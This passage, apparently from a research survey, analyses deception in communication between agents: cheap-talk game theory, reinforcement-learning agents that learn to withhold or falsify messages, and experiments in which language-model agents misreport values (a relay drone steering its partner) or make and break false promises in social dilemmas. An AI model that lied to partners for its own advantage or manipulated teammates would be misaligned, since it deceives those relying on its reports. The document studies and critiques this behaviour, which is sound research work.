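The hauler is right to follow the scout on both days, because this earns it an average of 1 each day. But it learns nothing about the scout's motives from the accurate report on the first day, since friendly and hostile scouts both tell the truth then. A record of accurate reports on small matters is weak evidence about what a sender will do when more is at stake.

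The scout's record is more informative when the hauler starts out more suspicious. Suppose the scout is friendly with probability only 0.4. In equilibrium, a hostile scout now tells the truth on the first day with probability 2/3. An accurate report raises the probability that the scout is friendly to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, because some hostile scouts would have lied on the first day. The hauler then follows the scout's report on the second day 70% of the time. Although the scout is more likely hostile than friendly, its first report is true 80% of the time and worth following.

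A receiver can try to protect itself by starting with small stakes and raising them gradually. In the first version of the example, where the scout is probably friendly, a hostile scout gains by waiting only if the second stake is more than twice the first. If there are many days and each day's stake is less than twice the previous day's, a hostile scout does best to lie on the first day, when a lie does the least harm. A sudden jump in the stakes gives it a reason to wait.

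All this assumes that the hauler always discovers a lie. Suppose instead that it discovers a lie with probability *q* and never suspects a true report. A hostile scout that lies on the first day then has a 1 − *q* chance of successfully lying again on the second. It tells the truth on the first day only if 5*q* is greater than 2, so it lies on both days when the hauler discovers fewer than 40% of lies.

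An agent can also build a reputation for doing what it has announced. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a patient player that meets a series of opponents, each for a short time. Before each encounter, the player privately learns something about its payoffs and announces what it intends to do. If it breaks its promise, it may have lied, or it may have found that it couldn't carry out the action. The paper's guarantee of a high payoff for the player requires opponents to be unsure which actions the player has available, or at least to believe that an honest player might make any of the possible announcements. Otherwise an unusual announcement could be enough to make the player look dishonest.

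### Misreporting to avoid looking biased

A well-meaning sender may also lie to protect its reputation. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) gives the example of a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. An adviser who thinks the policy is a mistake may still recommend it, because opposing it could make the policymaker suspect the adviser of racism and ignore later recommendations.

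The prospector and the dispatcher can get into the same situation. Suppose there are two sites, one after the other, and each is equally likely to need the whole fleet or no trucks. The prospector is equally likely to be well-meaning or biased. A well-meaning prospector suffers the same loss as the dispatcher, which is again the squared difference between the share sent and the share needed. A biased one wants as many trucks as possible at both sites. Errors at the second site do 12 times as much damage as errors at the first. The dispatcher has to decide about the second site without knowing what the first one needed.

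At the second site, prospectors no longer have a reputation to protect, so a well-meaning one tells the truth and a biased one asks for the whole fleet. If the dispatcher thinks the prospector is well-meaning with probability *μ*, its best response to a request for the whole fleet is to send a share of 1/(2 − *μ*).

Suppose the prospectors reported the same way at the first site. All the biased ones would ask for the fleet, but only half the well-meaning ones would. The dispatcher would therefore respond to a request by sending two thirds of the fleet and lowering its estimate of *μ* from 1/2 to 1/3. A report that the site needed no trucks would prove that the prospector was well-meaning.

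The table shows what this means for a well-meaning prospector whose first site does need the fleet.

| Report at the first site | Loss at the first site | Expected loss at the second site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The whole fleet" (true) | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| "No trucks" (false) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

After a truthful request, the dispatcher would send only 60% of the fleet in response to a second. The second site needs the whole fleet half the time, so the expected loss there is 12 × ½ × 0.4² = 0.96. The prospector prefers to leave the first site without trucks so that the dispatcher trusts its report about the second.

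The lie doesn't work in equilibrium, because the dispatcher foresees it. If well-meaning prospectors always reported that the first site needed no trucks, biased ones would say the same to gain trust. With these numbers, the only equilibrium at the first site is babbling, so the dispatcher learns nothing about the site or the prospector, even though a well-meaning prospector wants what the dispatcher wants.

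In Morris's own model, the receiver learns the true state after the first decision. But the adviser's information is imperfect, so a false report may have been an honest mistake, and the adviser is still tempted to avoid the message that looks suspicious. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its first message again conveys no information. A receiver that distrusts every report that looks self-serving may therefore stop receiving such reports from honest senders too.

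### A drone that relays a map

Huang and colleagues gave a language-model agent a chance to lie to a receiver that could not check its report. In their simulation, two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points, with −1 marking a hazard. In each round, a coordinator sends one drone, the relay, a list of target cells and their true values. The relay can also see the whole map, while the other drone sees neither the map nor the list. The relay tells the other drone which cells are available and what each is worth, and the other drone chooses one. The relay then takes one of the remaining cells and reports both choices to the coordinator.

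Huang and colleagues instructed both drones to maximise the team's total score first, and their own score only where this did not reduce the total. The relay drone still has a reason to lie under this ranking. If the two best cells are worth 2 and 1, the team gets 3 whichever drone takes which. The other drone chooses first, so after a truthful report it would take the 2 and leave the relay with the 1. With a false report, the relay can get the 2 and leave the other drone with the 1, without reducing the team's score.

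Huang and colleagues ran the simulation eight times, with four rounds per run and four reported values per round. Of the 128 values, 72 (56%) were false, and the share ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. They conclude that the deception was "a calibrated response to these competing pressures", meaning joint performance and individual advantage.

They print one run in full. The table shows the cells that the two drones took in it.

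| Round | Relay's cell: true value | Relay's cell: reported value | Other drone's cell: true value | Other drone's cell: reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

All eight false values in the table favour the relay, which scored 8 points while the other drone scored 4. The main text's version of this run mislabels some values as true or false, so the values themselves are a safer guide than the labels. That version also contains a ninth false value, a hazard reported as worth 1, which would not have helped the relay. The appendix lists this value as correctly reported and counts eight false values.

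This run is consistent with the relay lying for its own benefit. The relay gained only at the other drone's expense. The team got the highest possible score in every round, so the run doesn't show a trade-off between the team's score and the relay's. Huang and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

Across all eight runs, the most common false reports changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. Such a change can help the relay, depending on which cells the two drones then took. A better test would be to count the rounds in which the relay got the more valuable cell because of a false report, but Huang and colleagues don't give that number.

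The relay also changed more values than it needed to. In each round of the printed run, reporting the best cell as worthless would have been enough to send the other drone to the second-best one. If all 32 rounds were like these, 32 false values would have sufficed, but the relay sent 72. Also raising the second-best cell's value, perhaps to make the steering more reliable, would bring the total to 64. But in the run with 75% false values (12 of 16), at least four would have been for cells outside this swap. Some of the false values may therefore have been copying errors or arbitrary changes.

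The experiment had only one condition, so it can't separate these explanations or show how much of the 56% came from the individual reward. A control could have given the drones only the team's score to maximise. The relay would then have had no reason to mislead its partner, and the rate of false values would have shown how often it made mistakes. Huang and colleagues also don't reproduce the relay's instructions. They describe the relay as free to pass on the values faithfully or "strategically distort them". If the prompt offered the same choice, some of the false reports may have been a response to that suggestion.

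The experiment shows how little a good team result reveals about the messages behind it. In the printed run, the team scored 3 in every round, the same as it would have with truthful reports. A coordinator that watched only this score would have been as likely to see a warning sign after the truth as after a lie (*q* = *f*), and in that case the prospect of future rounds can't keep a sender honest. The individual choices would have been more informative, since the drone that chose first got the worse of the two best cells four times in a row. The coordinator knew the true values and received both choices, so it could have noticed this pattern without seeing the relay's messages to the other drone.

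## What reinforcement-learning agents learn to say

Unlike the relay drone, which already knew English and received written instructions, agents that learn purely by reinforcement start without a language or instructions. Their first messages are random symbols or numbers, which acquire meaning only through the rewards that follow. Many experiments on such agents date from 2018 to 2021 and trained small networks from scratch on simple games. These experiments are simple enough to show why some agents came to inform each other while others misled their partners or stopped communicating.

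### How a reward shapes a message

In the most common set-up, sending a message is one more action. The agent's network takes in an observation *o*, gives each possible message *m* a probability *π*(*m* | *o*), and draws one at random according to these probabilities. At the end of the round, the agent gets a reward *R*. A training algorithm called REINFORCE, which Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe as by far the most popular in this field, then changes the network's parameters *θ* by

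Δ*θ* = *α*(*R* − *B*) ∇ log *π*(*m* | *o*).

Here *α* is the step size, *B* is the reward the agent expected, and the last factor is the direction that makes the same message more likely after the same observation. A message becomes more likely if the round went better than expected and less likely if it went worse, whether or not the message was true.

Suppose the scout trains with a hauler that always believes it. At first the scout swaps the two dry tunnels in half its reports. A swapped map earns it ten units and a true one five, so the updates favor the swap. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of swapping and the step size is 0.1, 26 updates of average size raise the probability of a swap from 50% to 90%. The scout can learn this without intending to deceive or modeling what the hauler believes.

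Messages can also be lists of numbers that pass straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The training algorithm can then calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's action, and adjust the sender accordingly. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this method to train a self-interested agent *n*. They change its parameters *θ*ₙ in the direction

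E[ Σⱼ ∇ log *π*ʲ(*a*ʲ | *z*) *A*ⁿ ],

where *π*ʲ(*a*ʲ | *z*) is the probability of agent *j*'s action given what all the agents have observed, and *A*ⁿ is how much better than expected agent *n* did. The sum runs over all the agents, because what each one does depends partly on agent *n*'s messages. Training therefore adjusts those messages to make the others do whatever raised agent *n*'s own reward. To train a cooperative team, Blumenkamp and Prorok use the same expression with every agent's advantage in place of *A*ⁿ alone. The algorithm is otherwise the same, so the choice of reward determines whether it trains helpful messages or manipulative ones.

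### Why agents fall silent or keep changing their messages

Learners can get stuck in babbling even when they share a reward, because neither agent gains by being the first to use the messages. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, suppose the sender uses symbol 1 with probability ½ + *s* in state A and ½ − *s* in state B. The receiver chooses the action for A with probability ½ + *r* after symbol 1 and ½ − *r* after symbol 2. It then picks the right action with probability

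½ + 2*sr*.

If both agents earn 1 for the right action, a small increase in *s* raises their expected reward by 2*r* per unit, and a small increase in *r* raises it by 2*s*. Both gains are zero when the messages and responses are random, so two untrained agents have almost nothing to learn from. If chance pushes *s* and *r* slightly in the same direction, each strengthens the other, and the agents eventually settle on one of the two codes. This can take a long time, and in a larger task the agents may find other ways to earn rewards first. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, made communication easier to learn by adding training biases towards sending informative messages and responding to them, which improved the agents' performance.

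With conflicting rewards, the same calculation produces a cycle. Suppose the scout always marks the water correctly. Let *s* measure how far its reports on the two dry tunnels lean towards the truth, and *r* how far the hauler leans towards believing them. The hauler reaches the rich tunnel with probability ½ + 2*sr*, so the scout earns 7.5 − 10*sr* and the hauler earns 3.5 + 6*sr*. When the scout is mostly truthful, the hauler learns to trust it. The scout then learns to lie, and the hauler learns to reverse its reports. A truthful report now sends the hauler to the poor tunnel, so the scout learns to tell the truth again.

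If each robot keeps adjusting its own probability in proportion to how much the change affects its own reward, *s* and *r* circle around zero and never settle there. Over a full circle the robots average 7.5 and 3.5 units, the same as in the equilibrium where the scout reports only the water. The scout could be honest one day and lie on a later day, even though neither robot's reward function had changed.

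Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent sends a symbol before both act. Both agents see the payoff each would get from every combination of actions. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. Pairs with some common interest settled on one action each, and pairs with opposed interests cycled through actions without using the messages. Lowe and colleagues suggest that adapting directly to each other's actions was easier for the agents than learning a code.

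When the payoffs changed at random every round, the agents seemed to start communicating. Their messages predicted their own next actions. Lowe and colleagues measured this with a score they call speaker consistency, which is zero when the message gives no information about the action. The table shows the average score by number of actions.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
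| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol in place of the message | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message policy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages predicted actions equally well when they never reached the other agent, and even when the agents had not been trained to send them. The correlation arose because the same network layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. As the network learned to distinguish situations that called for different actions, the messages began to differ between those situations too. Most of the correlation disappeared when separate networks chose the actions and messages.

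To test whether receivers used the messages, Lowe and colleagues changed only the message. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, this had almost no effect on the receiver's choice. The payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about as well as the payoffs and message together.

A message can match or contradict its sender's next action without affecting what the receiver does. Researchers have to change the message and see whether the receiver responds before they can claim that it informed or misled anyone.

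### What individual rewards teach

Individual rewards make it easier for an agent to learn what its own actions achieve. Suppose ten agents work together, and each agent's reward varies by about one unit from round to round for reasons outside its control. One agent finds an action that adds one unit to its own reward. If it trains on that reward, it has to detect a difference of 1 against noise of about 1. If all ten train on their average reward, the difference is 0.1 and the noise, when independent between agents, is about 0.32. The agent would need ten times as many rounds to be equally sure that the action helped. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

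But individual rewards also remove an incentive to help others. In a group of ten agents, if one sends a message that adds one unit to each of the others' rewards, the average reward rises by 0.9 but the sender's reward stays the same. If the others compete with the sender, the message may reduce the sender's reward.

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, found evidence of both effects. In their system, IC3Net, each agent can broadcast its network's internal state as a list of numbers, and each receiver gets the average of what the others send. A learned gate controls whether an agent broadcasts at each step. Each agent trains on its own reward. Singh and colleagues compared IC3Net with CommNet, an earlier system that has no gate and trains all agents on their average reward.

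In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, cars that see only their own location have to cross a junction without colliding. The gate was kept open in this task, so IC3Net and CommNet differed mainly in their rewards. Both succeeded in 93% of runs on the easiest version. IC3Net succeeded in 89% on the medium version and 72% on the hardest, compared with 54% and 50% for CommNet. Individual rewards do not always help, though. On the hardest version without communication, agents with individual rewards succeeded in 35% of runs and agents with average rewards in 47%.

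In another task, ten units in the video game StarCraft had to find an enemy on a large map. IC3Net won 64% of games, though results varied widely between training runs. Agents with individual rewards but no communication won 35%, and CommNet won 9%. In a similar task, Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tended to gather before searching together. With an average reward, an agent could not tell how much it had contributed by searching elsewhere.

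Singh and colleagues also varied how one predator's success in finding a stationary prey affected the others' rewards. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, then earns 0.05 per step while it is there alone. When a second predator arrives, the first one's reward rises to 0.10 in the cooperative version, stays at 0.05 in the mixed version, and falls to 0.025 in the competitive version.

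The predators learned to use their gates in line with these incentives. Cooperating predators communicated almost all the time, while competing predators communicated rarely and mostly before they reached the prey, when sharing information could speed up their own search. Singh and colleagues then trained the prey with the predators and rewarded it with 0.05 per step until a predator found it. In the cooperative version, the prey communicated at first but eventually learned to stay silent, because its broadcasts helped the predators find it.

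These agents learned to withhold information, but the design gave them little chance to learn to misreport. Training adjusts the gate using the sender's own reward. It adjusts the content of a broadcast using the receivers' rewards as well, because the algorithm traces each receiver's success back through the messages it received, and all the agents share network parameters. Individual rewards therefore improved coordination at the junction without making the messages less useful.

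The competitive version also had limited competition, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because predators that share information early may all earn more. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) likewise criticize calling this setting "competitive".

### Bargaining with and without a shared reward

*Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of a shared reward more directly. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 10 for each kind of item. The agents take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If they reach a time limit that they don't know in advance, both get nothing.

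Some agents were self-interested and earned only the value of their own items. Others, which Cao and colleagues call prosocial, each earned the combined value of both agents' items. The agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding, or exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. With cheap talk only, an agent had to accept or refuse a proposal it couldn't see. The table gives the agents' total reward as a fraction of the highest possible total, averaged over 20 training runs.

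| Rewards | Visible proposals | Cheap talk | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Shared | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Cheap talk helped agents with a shared reward reach nearly the best possible division, but self-interested agents did about as well with it as without it. The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and they usually claimed everything in their hidden proposals.

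Cao and colleagues checked what the messages contained by training separate networks to guess the agents' private values from them. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. With self-interested agents, the networks were right 21% of the time for the agent that moved first and 25% for the other. With prosocial agents, they were right 26% and 81% of the time. One prosocial agent had learned to report its values and the other to use them, although the task gave both the same role.

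Cao and colleagues take the self-interested agents' failure to communicate as support for the theory of cheap talk, which they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But the theory allows some communication when the divergence is small, as with the prospector, who could still convey coarse information when its bias was small. The rules of this game explain the failure better. An agent whose proposal is hidden wants its partner to accept, so it would promise a generous share whatever it had proposed. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, and the partner learns nothing from it. Visible proposals remove this problem because they bind the agents.

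Communication also contributes little to the high scores of prosocial agents. They scored 0.95 without communicating, higher than self-interested agents scored under any condition. Agents that care about the total reward have no reason to compete for items, and one agent can take every item it values.

Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' cheap-talk result in this game. They found that one of the agents learned to hide its proposals. The cheap-talk figures may therefore depend on details of the game or the training.

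Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten, some prosocial and some self-interested, and measured how well it did against the prosocial members. With visible proposals and only one prosocial agent in the community, a self-interested agent that moved first got 81% of the value available to it. When every partner had an identifying label during training, it got 96%. The agent's internal representations of its partners also grouped them by reward, although it had seen only how they negotiated. An agent can thus learn about its partners' private rewards through repeated dealings, and a self-interested agent can use this knowledge to take more from the partners that care about its reward.

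### Misleading a team that has stopped learning

Self-interested agents that learn alongside each other may start ignoring each other's messages before any of them can gain from lying. Blumenkamp and Prorok gave a self-interested agent teammates that were easier to mislead. They first trained every member of a team to increase the team's total reward. They then paused the team's training and replaced one member with a newcomer that trained only on its own reward. Finally, they resumed the team's training.

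In the coverage tasks, six agents explore a grid, and each earns a reward for entering a free cell that no agent has entered before. In the second coverage task, only cells in the right half of the grid give rewards. In the path-planning task, sixteen agents have to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The table gives the average return per agent, first for the team and then for the newcomer.

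| Task | Original team | Newcomer cannot send messages | Newcomer sends messages | Team resumes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Coverage, right half only | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in the first and last tasks and more than tripled it in the second. In the coverage tasks, most of this gain came directly from the others. In the first task, the newcomer gained about 58 and the five team members together lost 65. In path planning, it gained about 20 while the other fifteen together lost about 287. Because the newcomer was trained on an individual reward, it had no reason to avoid harming the others, even when the harm was many times its own gain.

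To see what the agents were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network on the cooperative team's messages to reconstruct the sender's observations. In the first coverage task, the reconstructions scored 0.82 out of 1 for a team member and 0.29 for the newcomer. The low score could mean that the newcomer used a different code, but the team members still interpreted its messages in their own code, and their estimates of which cells had been covered became wrong. They were unlikely to discover these mistakes, just as a hauler that avoids a tunnel falsely reported as flooded is unlikely to discover that it is dry.

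The newcomer did not mislead the team when it had nothing to gain. In a version where it explored a separate area and did not compete with the team for cells, communication made no difference to anyone's performance. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained it only on its own return, with no reward for harming the team.

The frozen team resembled the hauler whose previous partners had all worked for a shared reward, and it could not learn from being misled. Once the team resumed training, it recovered most of its losses, and the newcomer then earned less in every task than when it could not send messages.

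In both stages, the side that had trained most recently did better. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not test what happens when both sides keep training, which they left to future work. The experiment therefore shows how vulnerable a team is after training ends, but not how much lying would remain if the newcomer could respond to the team's defences.

### How much agents convey as their interests diverge

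Noukhovitch and colleagues trained senders and receivers whose interests ranged from identical to completely opposed. Each agent has a target on a circle. The sender knows where the targets are, the receiver chooses a point after hearing the message, and each agent loses more the farther that point is from its own target. The bias is the angle between the targets, which ranges from 0°, where the agents want the same point, to 180°, where moving towards one target means moving away from the other, so no message can help both.

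The agents conveyed less information as the bias grew, and almost none once it reached 120°. They learned to communicate at intermediate biases using standard learning algorithms, although earlier experiments had found no communication between competing agents. *Emergent Language*, a survey of this field, reaches a compatible view.

According to *Emergent Language* (2024), meaningful communication may emerge between cooperating agents but not between fully competing ones, and some competition may be vital for making that communication resilient.

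Without any information, the receiver picks a point that is on average 90° from each agent's target. If messages bring that point closer to both targets, both agents gain from communicating. If they bring it closer only to the sender's target, the sender is steering the receiver at the receiver's expense, which Noukhovitch and colleagues call manipulation and distinguish from communication. The 90° average also helps explain why communication fades. A receiver that understood everything would pick its own target, and the distance from there to the sender's target is the bias. If the bias is above 90°, the sender would be better off if the receiver knew nothing.

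Equilibrium theory predicts even less communication than these agents learned. In the truck example, each interval had to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. On a circle, each arc would have to be longer than the one before it, and the first would have to be longer than the last, which is impossible for any bias above zero. Babbling is therefore the only equilibrium, yet the agents communicated at biases well above zero.

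### Learners that convey more than any equilibrium

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, explain how this can happen in the standard model of a biased sender. Their sender learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate *Q*(*x*, *m*) of the reward from each message *m* in each state *x*. After each round, it moves the estimate for the message it sent towards the reward *u* it received:

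*Q*(*x*, *m*) ← *Q*(*x*, *m*) + *α*[*u* − *Q*(*x*, *m*)].

The sender usually chooses the message with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries others at random. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy, rather than learning by trial and error, and responds to each message with the average of the states in which the sender would send it. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts, who learn how the algorithm behaves faster than its behavior changes.

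When the sender and receiver want the same action, babbling doesn't last. If one message becomes slightly more common in one state by chance, the receiver immediately treats it as evidence of that state. This raises the sender's reward for using the message there, and the association grows. The receiver's quick response avoids the long delay that two untrained learners face. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 possible states, any policy the sender settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

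None of their 1,000 simulations from each starting point reached 100%, even when the sender began by revealing every state. The sender's random experiments cause this shortfall. Since any message might be an experiment, the receiver chooses an action closer to the middle of the scale than the message suggests. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating, as it would with the receiver that subtracts two from every report, and this makes extreme messages less precise.

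Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 states, the sender's policy never settles if its bias is above 0.025. In their simulations, which used biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the messages kept changing in a regular pattern. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.40, so the sender wants the action 0.50. If the receiver currently takes each message literally, the sender does better by sending the message for 0.45. As the sender learns to do this, the receiver starts to interpret that message as something between 0.40 and 0.45. A sender in state 0.45 then gets too low an action and moves up to the next message.

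Once senders abandon the lowest messages, those messages are sent only in random experiments, so the receiver responds to them with an action near the middle of the scale. Senders in middle states discover this and start using the abandoned messages, and then senders begin moving to higher messages again. In the highest states, senders have no higher messages to move to, so they permanently share one or more of the top messages, much as they do in the equilibria with lying costs.

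Although the meanings of messages keep changing, at any given moment most messages sent in states below the highest ones reveal the state almost exactly. In the simulations, both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the same game. The sender benefits from learning slowly. Because it finds each profitable exaggeration only by trial and error, its messages retain more information than those of a sender in equilibrium, and the receiver corrects for each exaggeration as soon as it appears.

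Unlike agents in equilibrium, learners are still finding changes that raise their rewards. They can therefore communicate less than an equilibrium allows, as when two agents with a shared reward never discover a code, or more, as when a sender hasn't yet found all the lies that would raise its reward. How much the receiver loses depends on how quickly it adapts. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always kept up, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's frozen team could not adapt at all and lost heavily.

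Calvano and colleagues expect communication to get worse if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender, possibly until the messages carry no information (babbling), but they have not tested this. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both agents learn by reinforcement and the messages still convey substantial information. Calvano and colleagues' own results come from a sender that stores a separate estimate for every state and message, so they may not apply to agents with large neural networks.

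The best training schedule also depends on the agents' rewards. If the sender reduces its random experiments very slowly, it nearly always learns to reveal everything to a receiver with the same interests. If their interests differ, the same schedule lowers the sender's final reward. A designer who doesn't know whether the agents' interests match therefore can't choose a schedule that is best in both cases.

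## What language-model agents say when their payoffs differ

Language-model agents learned human language from text before playing, so they can communicate in it from the first round, whereas the networks in the reinforcement-learning experiments had to invent a code. Developers have usually also trained the language models to be honest and helpful.

The individual reward also works differently, because researchers in the experiments below state the payoffs in a prompt rather than training the agent on them. They add an instruction such as "Your goal is to maximize your final payout," but a low payout has no consequence for the model. The experiments therefore measure how far a model follows that instruction when it conflicts with habits from training.

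An agent in such an experiment may send a false message because of its payoffs, because its role calls for deceit, or because of how the prompt is worded. Researchers can separate these causes only by varying one while keeping the others fixed, and few have done so.

### Broken promises and false reports

Most of these experiments concern promises. A report about a map is true or false when it is sent, but a promise concerns an action the sender has yet to take. If an agent promises to order a cheap dish while planning to order an expensive one, it misreports its intention. If it means the promise but changes its mind after hearing the others, it breaks the promise without having misreported anything. The other agents see the same broken promise in both cases.

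Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models keep public promises. They used six games, each with three to five players:

- In the diner's dilemma, the players split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the player who eats it and costs 8. A cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2.
- In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and puts any number into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally.
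- In the weakest link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5. It earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.
- In the tragedy of the commons, each player catches up to five fish and keeps them. If the total is more than three fish per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer earns 0. The others earn 1 if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does.
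- In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying home earns 0.

In each prompt, Shi and colleagues told the model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice and brief reasons. They had assigned all the announcements themselves, so the model had announced nothing and had no live partners. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and counted it as a lie if it differed from the model's assigned announcement. Their design lists 1,347 scenarios, but their results cover only about 756 per model.

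On average the models broke 56.6% of the promises. The rates ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57% and GPT-5 at 64%.

A model that ignored its own announcements would contradict them 67% of the time on average, however it chose its actions. The scenario counts imply that each possible announcement came up equally often, whatever the others had announced, so such a model would contradict its announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, and the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were within three points of that, so these models seem to have treated the announcement as irrelevant. The average model kept its promises somewhat more often than a model that ignored them would.

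### Whether the broken promise paid

The temptation to break a promise is clearest in the public goods game. With three players, each token in the pool returns half a token to every player. A model that announces five tokens and contributes none gains 2.5 tokens if the others keep their promises, while each of them loses 2.5. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 83% of their promises in this game, the same rate as a player that never contributes anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42% and 49%, depending on the group size, and Qwen3-30B broke none. All the models had the same payoffs and prompt, so the differences must come from the models.

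Breaking a promise can also help everyone. In one scenario, three players share a lake that can bear a catch of nine fish. The model has announced two fish and the other two players four each, so the lake would collapse. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and earns 1 instead of 0. Shi and colleagues call such a deviation win-win, because the model gains and the group is no worse off. When a win-win deviation was available, the models took it 73% of the time, compared with an average of 38% for deviations that would have benefited the model at the group's expense. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every chance to gain at the group's expense in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma.

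The classification assumes that the other players keep their promises. Suppose two players announce that they will volunteer. If one backs out, it earns 1 and the other still prevents the disaster, so the deviation counts as win-win. If both back out for this reason and nobody else volunteers, everyone earns −5.

None of the gains came from deception, because the announcements were fixed and nobody responded to them. The model gained from its action and would have gained as much if it had announced that action truthfully. The experiment therefore tests whether a model treats a promise as binding, but not whether it would make a false promise to influence others. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned promises to break their own too. That isn't certain, because a model may be less likely to keep a promise it only reads about in a prompt than one it made itself.

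Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasons models gave for 20,428 broken promises. In 54% of cases, the reasons either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a change. The paper concludes that most models broke promises without showing awareness of it, but such cases were the majority for only four of the nine models. They made up about 89% of GPT-5-nano's broken promises and 21% of Qwen3-235B's. The prompt asked for brief reasons, so a model may have noticed the contradiction and left it out.

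Some broken promises may be errors. In one printed example, Qwen3-30B argues that it should keep its promise to catch no fish and concludes "Thus, 0 is optimal", but then catches five.

### False promises made in advance

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models write their own announcements and play with live partners. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After seeing all the actions and payoffs, each agent rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5, and the prompt for the next plan included these ratings.

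Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 conditions, with 20 ten-round trials in each. They counted a promise as broken when an agent's action differed from its announcement, and the breach as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the agent's private plan.

The table shows results for groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. Each cell gives the share of broken promises and the average payoff per round. The second column gives the highest average payoff the group could reach.

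| Game | Best possible | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 3.0 | 97%, 2.00 | 27%, 2.00 | 98%, 2.99 |
| El Farol bar | 4.0 | 49%, −0.88 | 37%, 0.71 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 3.0 | 74%, 1.12 | 54%, 1.15 | 10%, 2.05 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0.8 | 29%, −0.73 | 62%, −1.39 | 66%, −0.38 |
| Public goods | 7.5 | 26%, 5.15 | 20%, 5.59 | 88%, 5.38 |
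| Weakest link | 5.0 | 15%, 0.62 | 0%, 5.00 | 25%, 2.44 |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Llama broke 10% of its promises in one game and 99% in another. The payoffs explain only part of this variation. In the weakest link game, an agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing if the others work harder, so it has no reason to falsely announce a high effort. Claude kept every promise in this game and earned the maximum, but GPT and Llama faced the same payoffs, broke some of their promises and earned much less.

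In the diner's dilemma, an agent could gain from a false promise. Ordering the expensive dish always earns an agent 3.8 more than ordering the cheap one, and lowers each of the other four agents' payoffs by 1.2, so even an agent that plans to order the expensive dish wants the others to order the cheap one. A promise to order the cheap dish is therefore not self-signalling, and the theory predicts that the others will ignore it. The GPT agents behaved as predicted. They promised to order the cheap dish, all ordered the expensive one, and rated their trust in each other at 1.2 out of 5. Almost all their promises were false, and each agent earned 2.00, the same as it would have without messages.

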